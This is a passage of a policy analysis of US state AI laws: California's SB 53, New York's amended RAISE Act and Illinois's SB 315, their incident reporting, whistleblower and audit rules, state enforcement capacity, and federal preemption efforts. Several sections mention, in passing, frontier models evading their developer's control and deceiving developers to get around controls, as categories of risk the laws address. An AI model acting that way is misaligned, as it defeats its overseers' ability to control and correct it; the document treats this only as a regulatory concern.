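California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, included liability for developers, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists among the bill's most controversial provisions. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose recommendations formed the basis for SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach". An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

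New York's original RAISE Act was much stricter. Developers would have needed "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and the act would have barred them from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed the promised amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act imposes no general duty to make a model safe. Colorado's legislators made a similar change in May, when they replaced a duty of reasonable care with requirements to provide notices and explanations.

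Illinois followed on July 6, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Safety framework | Publish, follow and review yearly | The same, but described "in detail" | The same as California |
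| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | The same | The same |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Every year, plus a share of the state's costs |
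| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

The three states' laws share definitions, and a frontier developer could satisfy all of them with one sufficiently detailed framework. For these developers, that makes for a weak case behind the December 1 complaint by CCIA, the technology trade association, that inconsistent state laws raise compliance costs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as a common regulatory model, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of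 the US AI market (Dougherty 2026), so a developer could hardly avoid them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same emerging consensus.

### What a safety framework must cover

A framework is a company's written procedure for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) from theft. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must within 30 days publish the new version and explain why it made the change.

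A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. The system cards that companies already publish can serve this purpose. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

Some of the most serious risks may come from unreleased models. A company might use a new model to write its own software for months, and the model might learn to get around the company's controls. Large developers therefore have to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. In California, a developer can choose a different reasonable schedule by informing the state, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to the change.

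The acts also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

### What counts as a catastrophe

All three acts define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

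- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The limit to single incidents excludes harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 towns, each would be a separate incident, and the companion chatbot laws would be more relevant than these acts. A fall in share prices, however large, does not count as property damage.

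Human involvement affects whether a cyberattack risk qualifies, but not whether a weapons risk does. The risk qualifies if a terrorist follows a model's instructions for making a pathogen. But if a criminal directs a model throughout an attack on a hospital network, the cyberattack category probably does not apply, because a person was supervising. This distinction is hard to justify, since patients suffer the same harm whether or not a person supervises the attack.

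Information that people could readily find elsewhere does not count. This exclusion partly addresses an objection from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) argued that the real danger lies in access to the materials for a weapon and that regulating models would create a bureaucratic burden. Controls on materials are important for biological and chemical weapons, but they do nothing about a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

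### Incident reports and SB 53's first year

The duty to report covers fewer events than the term "critical safety incident" suggests. A developer must report harm caused by a catastrophic risk, and loss of control or unauthorized access to model weights that kills or injures someone. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

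Developers must report stolen model weights only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft, even though it might be the worst security failure in the company's history. Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that developers must report before anyone has been harmed.

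The reporting deadlines differ more than most of the acts' other terms. If a developer discovers a reportable incident at noon on Monday, March 1, 2027, its reports to New York and Illinois are due by noon on Thursday, and its report to California is due by March 16. The developer will probably send all three reports on the shorter schedule. All three acts provide for accepting compliance with an equivalent federal standard instead, but Illinois would do so only if that standard also required comparable audits.

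The public still knows very little about how SB 53 has worked. Developers' incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymized summary of them until 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. A penalty would be easier to notice because the attorney general has to sue for it, but no suit appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

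California's first incident summary may also be weak evidence of compliance. If it records no incidents, developers may have had no serious problems, or they may have had several that fell outside the definition. The frameworks are better evidence because anyone can read them, but they do not show whether a company did what it promised.

### Employees who report dangers

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company skipped a test. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting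 channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, she can recover attorney's fees. These protections cover only employees with safety jobs, so a technician without one who sees a colleague copying model weights would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

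Illinois copied most of California's whistleblower rules. Its internal reporting duties are almost the same as California's, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine counts them among the Illinois act's distinctive features. Illinois left out California's provisions on burden of proof and attorney's fees. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on other labor laws.

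Brennen notes that Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protection and does not require frontier developers to assess risks, report incidents or undergo audits. An employee there can warn about a danger, but the state has no safety framework of its own for judging what the company did.

### Illinois's yearly audits

A large developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. This requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large. The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The first public reports may not appear until late 2028.

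The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment cannot depend on the audit's result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor needs relevant technical expertise and access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and take no copies.

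The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report. The audit does not directly cover the sections on incident reporting and whistleblowers, though it can check whether the developer followed its framework's procedures for handling incidents.

A developer that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million. Bad audit results carry no automatic penalty, but the attorney general could use them as evidence that the developer broke its own framework. A $1 million penalty would be 0.2 percent of the minimum revenue for a company to count as large, so publicity may deter companies more than the penalty does.

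### A weak framework that a company follows exactly

Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as biologically dangerous only if it can guide a complete novice through every step of making a new pathogen. The company's own staff test for this once, a week before release. The model falls short, although it helps trained biologists a great deal, and the company releases it without extra safeguards, having done everything its framework describes.

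The company has probably complied with SB 53. The act requires it to describe how it approaches dangerous capabilities but lets it choose its own threshold. California could object if the framework left out one of the ten topics, or if the company misled the public by calling its safeguards the strongest in the industry. New York could also object to a vague description, since its act requires detail, though a detailed account of a poor test would still satisfy that requirement.

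The Illinois audit would not fix a weak framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits confirm that companies comply "with their own standards". An auditor could therefore find full compliance with a weak framework and recommend nothing stronger.

These rules can penalize a company that does more testing than its competitor. A company that promises twenty tests and completes nineteen has broken its framework and could owe a penalty, while a competitor that promises five and completes all five has not. This gives companies a reason to promise fewer tests.

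Akerman compares the Illinois act to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge it. The comparison has some merit. Scientists and journalists could read a weak framework and criticize it, large customers could choose another developer, and a company that lowered its standards would have to explain the change publicly. An employee who believed a model posed a specific and substantial danger could report it even if the company had followed its framework.

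But investors who dislike a company's disclosures can refuse to buy its shares, and people who might die in an epidemic have no similar way to avoid the risk. The original RAISE Act would have been more useful here because the state could have argued that the safeguards were not "appropriate". However, developers could not have known in advance what a court would consider appropriate.

### California's state-recognized auditors

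California does not require frontier developers to undergo audits, but in September 2026 it passed two laws to make auditors more trustworthy. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organizations, which must first show expertise in assessing AI risks. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to publish the criteria and application rules. (GovBuddy's own summary still describes a new standards commission, which does not appear in the final text.)

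Assembly Bill 1405 covers AI auditors more generally. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A March 2026 version also prohibited conflicts of interest and had the state collect reports of misconduct, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That is a large sum for supervising a profession that barely exists, but the auditors will also have work outside frontier safety, including the child safety audits California now requires of some chatbot operators.

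As in Illinois, the company being assessed may pay the verification organization, at market rates and regardless of the result. The agency can write procedures for suspending an organization that misrepresents its work or has a conflict of interest. Illinois has no equivalent accreditation system. A developer there might choose an organization that California has designated, but the first Illinois audits could begin before California has designated any.

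Passing an audit brings only a modest legal benefit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a defendant's audit under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If a patient sued the maker of a medical program that missed an obvious emergency, the maker could show the jury a recent audit, and the patient could reply that the auditor never tested for such emergencies. Colorado's abandoned 2024 act would have given developers more protection by presuming that those who followed it had used reasonable care.

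WilmerHale counts California as the third state with a verification law, after Connecticut and Virginia, and describes all three as "imposing" an auditing framework. But under California's SB 813, hiring a verification organization is expressly voluntary. Virginia has only ordered a study, so it has no system yet for accrediting or paying auditors and offers no legal benefit for passing an audit. WilmerHale gives no details of Connecticut's terms. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the nation, which is fair at least when SB 813 is compared with Virginia's study.

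### Whether outside audits are worth requiring

Without an auditor, a state has to rely largely on the company's own account. A framework might promise that outside experts will test every model before release, but the public cannot see whether the company gave them two months or two days. An auditor can read the contracts and test records. Employees can also report violations, but they risk their careers, and some violations may be visible only to someone who compares records from several departments.

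Legislators in California and New York also saw this case for audits but dropped them. The NYU Stern center reports that New York removed its audit requirement after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. Illinois kept its requirement despite fierce lobbying, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join.

The main objection is that the standards and the independent experts do not exist yet. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but accountants developed those standards for financial records. There are no comparable rules for auditing an AI company's tests for biological risk. California's SB 813 provides for working groups to identify standards, which suggests that the field has not yet agreed on them.

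An auditor doesn't need a scientific consensus on biological risk to do the audits Illinois requires, which check whether a company ran the tests it promised, used the evaluators it named and got the approvals its framework calls for. The lack of consensus is a much stronger objection to an audit that would judge whether the framework is good enough. Illinois's audits are feasible because they check only whether a company followed its framework, but this also means they cannot catch a weak one.

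Auditor independence is the more difficult problem. If only six companies need these audits, an auditor that loses one client loses a sixth of its potential market. Even with a rule against paying for a good result, the auditor could still worry about losing next year's contract. Many people with the right expertise have worked for the companies they would audit, or may hope to.

Illinois requires auditors to disclose their staff's conflicts of interest and lets the public see the signed report, with redactions. Those rules help, and so would California's planned power to disqualify bad auditors. Financial auditors have long worked for the companies they examine, so the arrangement can function, though accounting scandals have shown how it fails. A state could reduce the pressure on auditors to please developers by assigning the auditor and billing the developer. It could collect the money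 much as New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of administering their acts.

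## Who enforces the laws and with what resources

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire auditors to check them for violations. Under most other state AI laws, violations are discovered only if an official investigates or somebody complains. Giving an attorney general the power to seek $20,000 for each missing notice achieves little if the office has nobody free to read the complaints. New York City, for example, could fine employers over their hiring software from July 2023, but when state auditors phoned in test complaints, three-quarters of the calls never reached the agency in charge.

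### Who can act, and for how much

Attorneys general enforce most of these laws. Some laws rely on a specialist agency instead, and a few also let the people harmed sue.

| Law | Who can act | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, automated decisions | Attorney general only | $20,000 per violation |
| California, SB 53 on frontier developers | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
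| New York, algorithmic pricing notice | Attorney general | $1,000 per violation |
| Utah, disclosure of AI | State consumer protection agency | $2,500 per violation |
| New York City, hiring-tool audits | City consumer and worker agency | $1,500 per violation per day |
| California, SB 1119 on children's chatbots | Public prosecutors; injured children can sue for damages | $15,000 per affected child, if intentional |
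| Illinois, AI in employment | State human rights agency; workers can also sue | Depends on the claim |

Colorado's figure comes from its general consumer protection law, because any violation of the automated decisions act is a deceptive trade practice, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026). If the furniture retailer refused 50 card applicants and sent none of them the required explanation, it could owe up to $1 million, assuming each missing explanation counts as one violation.

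Attorneys general can demand documents and testimony before they file a suit, so they can see files that a rejected applicant cannot. Many are also elected, and Benesch's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026) argues that this pushes them to act early on AI because voters care about it. Being elected probably also affects which laws they enforce, making them quicker to pursue a case about a chatbot that harmed a child than one about a lender that failed to explain its refusals.

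Private plaintiffs don't depend on a state budget. Starting in January 2027, users will be able to recover their actual damages under the companion chatbot laws in Washington and Oregon, according to Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026). But a plaintiff has to know that software played a part and prove that it caused her a loss. Software's role is easier to discover for a parent who can read the chat log on a child's phone than for a rejected job applicant, who may see only the rejection.

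### Colorado's sixty days

Colorado's sixty-day right to cure lasts until January 1, 2030, but not every violation is curable. A lender can send a missing explanation late, but it is harder to see how a landlord could cure failing to review an applicant's rejection once another tenant has moved in.

Until 2030, a business that overlooked the act can avoid a penalty by fixing the problem when the attorney general's letter arrives. A business that decides to ignore the act until it gets a letter is taking a bigger risk, because the attorney general does not have to give a cure period for knowing violations. The office must be able to show that the business knew, which may require the company's internal emails.

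The attorney general's stated focus on "egregious and intentional violations" fits this scheme. Intentional violations are also knowing ones, so the office plans to start with businesses that have no right to the sixty-day cure period. A business that makes an honest mistake gets the cure period and is also a low priority for enforcement. Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the office to write this policy into the rules and to specify that "knowing" and "repeated" violations mean systemic or uncorrected ones. The request makes sense for "repeated", since a bank that makes 100,000 decisions a year will make the same mistake twice. It is less convincing for "knowing", because a single violation can be deliberate. The policy may also change after Attorney General Phil Weiser leaves office in January 2027, since his successor can choose other priorities.

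Starting in January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report to legislators how many suits the office has filed and completed, how many cure periods it has offered, and how many businesses failed to use them. But the same subsection of the act contains both this requirement and the cure provision, and it expires on January 1, 2030. Unless legislators renew it, they will receive only two reports, and neither will cover enforcement after the cure provision expires.

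The attorney general's first suit may come even later, because a federal court ordered him in April 2026 not to begin enforcement until he had finished the rules and the court had ruled in xAI's case.

### What states have budgeted

Colorado's legislature gave the Department of Law, which the attorney general runs, $46,190 to carry out the automated decisions act in the fiscal year ending in June 2027. That pays for 0.4 of a lawyer's post, and the fiscal note assigns the time to consultation and rulemaking. Overheads bring the total to $56,286, which is less than the sum of three maximum penalties. The estimate for the following year is zero.

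The first estimate was about twice as high, at $100,403 and 0.8 of a post. The Colorado Joint Budget Committee's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026) attributes the cut to new information from the department. The Colorado Attorney General's office then wrote rules for the chatbot act in the same rulemaking, although the act did not require any.

The department can still enforce the act, because the fiscal note estimates only additional spending and the department already has lawyers who handle deceptive trade practices. Legislative staff expect it to rank complaints about automated decisions alongside all its other consumer complaints and investigate as resources allow. They also assume that businesses will obey the law, so they expect few new court cases. If that assumption is wrong, the same investigators will have to handle complaints about unexplained loan refusals along with those about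 roofers and car dealers.

The fees that New York and Illinois will charge large developers are a more secure source of money for their frontier safety acts. No state has yet charged similar fees to enforce laws on hiring or lending, where thousands of businesses would have to share the cost. Colorado's appropriation is less than 1 percent of California's lowest yearly estimate for supervising AI auditors. California's estimate is higher partly because it covers a permanent registry, while Colorado's money pays for a few months of drafting, but the difference suggests how little Colorado has set aside for continuing oversight.

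### The audit of New York City's hiring law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144, the city's bias audit law, between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

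The auditors interviewed staff at three city agencies, read the department's procedures and placed test calls to 311, the city's help line. Three of the 12 calls reached the right place, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT company that also reports two genuine complaints in two years. Twelve calls are too few for a precise failure rate, but some failures were basic. One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city had not recorded most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools.

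The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies whose published bias audits the department had already reviewed. They found at least 17 potential violations, where the department had found one problem. These involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. None was proven, and a single company could account for several. The department had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though both were available.

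The sample of 32 companies probably overstates compliance. The department took it from research by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union on employers that had published audits, so it would not include an employer that ignored the law completely. Such employers are hard to identify from outside because, under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the furniture retailer gives a score 40 percent of the weight and an interview 60 percent, it needs no audit. An official who finds no audit on the retailer's website would have to ask how it makes decisions to know whether it has broken the law.

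The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it waited for complaints because its resources were limited. Its lack of resources supports those who doubt that states can enforce these laws. The department also had little basis for judging how common violations were, because it had received only two complaints and would have missed most complaints made by phone.

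Of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, the department accepted 10 fully and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and more technical advice. It declined to study why complaints are so rare, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. DLA Piper warns employers that they may face much stricter enforcement as a result. That seems likely for employers that draw complaints, but an employer that posts nothing and draws none is hardly more exposed than before.

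### Where capacity is growing

States have been adding staff as federal agencies change their priorities, according to DLA Piper's *The State AG Dispatch* (2026). Elizabeth Maxeiner, antitrust chief in the Illinois attorney general's office, told a lawyers' conference in March 2026 that a perceived decline in federal merger enforcement had sped up state investment in antitrust work. States had hired former staff of the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. These hires can help with cases on pricing algorithms, but testing a hiring model for bias takes different skills.

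California's privacy cases are better evidence of technical ability. In February 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a $2.75 million settlement with Disney, the largest so far under the California Consumer Privacy Act. Many browsers can send websites a signal that the user does not want companies to sell their data. Investigators found that Disney applied this signal only to the device that sent it, even when the viewer had logged in to an account that worked on several devices. Finding such a fault means checking how a service behaves on more than one device, which is closer to testing an AI system than reading a privacy policy is. California's rules on automated decisions fall under the same law, so the attorney general's office can use this experience when those rules take effect in January.

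Legislatures have also widened some investigators' powers. In March 2026 Washington extended its attorney general's power to demand documents before suing, so that it covers suspected discrimination and wage theft. A 2026 Colorado act lets the Department of Law make data-sharing agreements with certain other state agencies, according to the General Assembly's *Department of Law Legislative Report*. That could help if one of those agencies hears about a faulty tool first. New York's governor has proposed a new office to enforce AI disclosures and oversee digital safety.

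Offices that lack staff can work together. Regulators from seven states, including California and Colorado, founded the Consortium of Privacy Regulators in April 2025 to share expertise and coordinate investigations. In April 2026, Minnesota's attorney general and 33 others won a jury verdict in an antitrust case against Live Nation and Ticketmaster. The case did not involve AI, but it showed that states can take a large company through a long trial without a federal agency leading.

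### The cases so far

The main state actions over AI from 2025 to May 2026 are below. Most come from the accounts by DLA Piper and Benesch.

| State | Target and concern | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Instacart's pricing experiments | Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | Inquiry |
| California | Grocers, hotels and retailers that may set individual prices | California Consumer Privacy Act | Inquiry |
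| California | Image generators and sexual deepfakes | Not stated | Investigation |
| Connecticut | Image generators and sexual deepfakes | Not stated | Investigation |
| Kentucky | A chatbot platform and harm to minors | Not stated | Investigation |
| Texas | Chatbot companies' marketing and effects on mental health | Deceptive marketing | Investigation |
| Florida | Chatbot companies' marketing and effects on mental health | Deceptive marketing | Investigation |
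| Florida | A chatbot's role in a violent incident | Criminal law | Criminal investigation |
| Pennsylvania | Character Technologies' "Emilie" | Medical Practice Act | Suit; company later bankrupt |
| Massachusetts | Earnest, a student lender, and its AI underwriting | Consumer protection and fair lending law | $2.5 million settlement |
| Several states | A large landlord and software-assisted rents | Antitrust law | Settlement |

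Only New York's inquiry clearly rests on a statute written for algorithms. Three of the investigations have no stated legal basis, so between one and four of the eleven cases rest on such a statute. Neither settlement relied on an AI law. Pennsylvania's medical board brought the Emilie suit, though Benesch credits the state's attorney general.

This is partly because Colorado's act and most of the companion chatbot laws do not take effect until 2027, and an investigation can take years. But New York's and California's chatbot laws and Illinois's law on AI in employment were in force by January 2026, and none of them is the stated basis of a case on the list.

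Older laws also have advantages for the state. Every state can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a deception case may not require much proof about how a model works. If a company advertises that its software almost never makes mistakes, internal records showing otherwise may be enough. In 2024, Texas investigated a health care technology company over its claims about a generative AI product.

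A claim under an older law can also avoid the concessions businesses won in the new ones. Colorado's cure period applies only to violations of the automated decisions act, and the act leaves other claims intact. Suppose the furniture retailer tells card applicants that its staff make every credit decision, when software makes them all. The attorney general could probably sue over that false statement under the older consumer protection provisions without giving the retailer sixty days to fix it.

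Most entries on the list are investigations that may end without a finding, so the list measures activity better than results. Still, a company under investigation has to hire lawyers and hand over documents whatever the outcome. If several states investigate together, a settlement can require changes across the country, as Benesch points out, so one successful case may protect people in states that didn't take part.

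### Whether weakly enforced laws still change conduct

Even when officials seldom enforce a law, a company may obey it for fear of bad publicity, a lawsuit, or losing a customer or its insurance. New York City's Local Law 144 offers a test of publicity as an incentive, since it relies on employers publishing the results of their own bias audits. In early 2024, researchers from Cornell and other organizations checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Some of the others may not have used a tool the law covers, but the low number suggests that publicity was a weak incentive. It may even have discouraged compliance, because publishing poor results gives rejected candidates evidence against the employer, and the city has rarely sought fines from employers that publish nothing.

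Contracts are a more promising route. A Colorado lender will need its vendor's help to explain refusals, so it has good reason to demand the necessary documents before buying. Vendors that cannot supply them may lose the sale, even if the attorney general never contacts either company. Benesch advises businesses to negotiate audit rights and a clear division of responsibility with their vendors. A national bank can insist on such terms, but a small landlord will usually have to take the vendor's standard contract.

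Colorado bans contract clauses that shift a company's liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other party. A vendor that sells a biased tool, for example, cannot make the lender pay for the vendor's share of the fault. The ban has an exception for a developer that met its disclosure duties if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer did not intend.

The act expressly allows companies to claim on insurance for such liabilities. An insurer could do some of the state's work by asking for test results before it covers a lender's software, or by charging more if there are none. But a lender whose policy pays for its mistakes also has less reason to avoid them. Which effect is stronger depends on whether insurers can tell a well-tested system from a poor one, which public regulators still struggle to do.

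Lawsuits probably put the most pressure on companies. Colorado's act creates no new right to sue, but it preserves existing rights, and the paperwork it requires could help people use them. A lawyer who collects a few dozen of a bank's explanation letters might see a discriminatory pattern that no single applicant could. A California law in force since January 2026 also prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Utah has a similar rule for generative AI.

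Many of the most prominent private suits, however, do not depend on AI statutes. In one described by Alston & Bird, the family of a mass shooting victim alleges negligence and a defective product because the gunman used a chatbot to plan the attack. In another, an insurer is suing a chatbot developer for practicing law without a license, after the chatbot allegedly drafted 44 court filings to try to reopen a settlement. Companies would have had to respond to suits like these even without state AI laws, so an improvement in chatbot safety would not prove that a chatbot statute worked.

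A statute can still make such a suit easier to win. To prove negligence, a family has to persuade a jury that the company took less care than it should have, and without a statute the two sides can argue at length about what a careful chatbot company does. Once a state requires a protocol for users who talk about suicide, an operator that never wrote one will find it very hard to claim it was careful, even if the attorney general never noticed the violation.

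## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Since 2025, the White House and its allies in Congress have used a budget bill, an executive order, lawsuits, a threat to withhold money and a proposed agency statement to try to stop states from regulating AI. By early December 2026, none of these had overridden a state AI law, although a lawsuit had put enforcement of Colorado's law on hold.

### What can displace a state law

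Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by stating in a statute that states may not regulate a subject, as it did for self-insured health plans. Courts can also find that Congress preempted state law by implication if a business cannot obey both laws, if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, or if Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for the states.

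A federal statute is therefore the most reliable way to override state law. An agency rule can also preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject and the agency followed the required procedure. A policy statement, in which an agency explains how it reads existing law, does not have the force of a rule.

A funding condition leaves the state law in place but gives the state a financial reason to repeal it or stop enforcing it. The state can refuse the money. Congress must state such conditions clearly, and the executive branch generally cannot add any that Congress did not authorize.

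A lawsuit also relies on existing federal law. The federal government or a company asks a judge to find that the state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. If the judge agrees, the court can block the state from enforcing the law.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can tell government lawyers to sue and agencies to review grants, but it does not bind state legislators. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticized headlines that reported otherwise. If the furniture retailer stopped telling Illinois applicants about its ranking tool because of the president's order, it would still be breaking Illinois law.

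| Attempt | Instrument | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Statute | The Senate removed it from the budget bill |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Order to federal officials | Binds no state |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Recommendations to Congress | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Discussion draft of a statute | Not enacted; part of it became the FRONTIER Act |
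| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Policy statement | Still a proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bill | Not enacted; lapses when this Congress ends |

### The moratorium that failed in 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate considered a version tied to broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the proposal would have preempted every state AI law that was not generally applicable and replaced those laws with "essentially nothing".

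That gap was a political weakness and raised a constitutional question. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that Congress cannot order states not to legislate. A valid preemption clause must regulate private parties, for example by giving companies a right to operate free of certain state rules. A court might have read the moratorium as giving AI companies such a right, so the objection, though serious, probably would not have invalidated it.

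Republican leaders tried again that autumn. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating new preemption language that they hoped to attach to the annual defense bill. President Trump wrote the same month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Jung (2026) recalls in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Congress left the language out of the bill. Several prominent Republicans had opposed it, including Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. Senator Josh Hawley, who had helped defeat the first moratorium, suggested that industry lobbying had revived the idea.

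### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It required the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Commerce Department was to list problematic state laws. States with "onerous" laws would lose access to "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, a federal program that pays for broadband networks. These funds are the money left over after a state has paid for the networks themselves.

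California had the most laws to defend against federal override because it has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

The order also called for a legislative proposal that should leave certain subjects to the states, including child safety, most rules on data centers, and states' own purchases and use of AI. These exemptions restrict what the president's advisers may recommend to Congress, but they do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. However, the White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

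In April the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado over its AI law. Levy's June report that the White House had given no indication of going to court against such a law therefore needs correcting. Levy also reported no indication that the White House had withheld money, and no state appears to have lost broadband money.

The president cannot void state laws, but the White House has had more success directly pressuring Republican legislators not to pass them. In Utah, the frontier safety bill died after the White House opposed it. The same pressure had little effect in Illinois, where Democrats hold power. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the state's frontier safety act, told Levy, "we're pretty independent". Illinois Republicans did not side with the president either, and the bill passed almost unanimously.

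### The White House framework of March 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House released the proposal that the order had called for, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House proposed that states should not regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States also should not unduly burden lawful uses of AI, or penalize developers when other people use their models unlawfully. They could still enforce generally applicable laws to protect children, including laws on AI-generated sexual abuse material.

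The rule about other people's conduct could end some negligence claims against chatbot makers, depending on how Congress wrote it. For example, if a gunman plans an attack with a chatbot's help, his victims' families may argue that the chatbot's maker was negligent. The framework has no legal force, and Congress has not enacted it.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft and the FRONTIER Act

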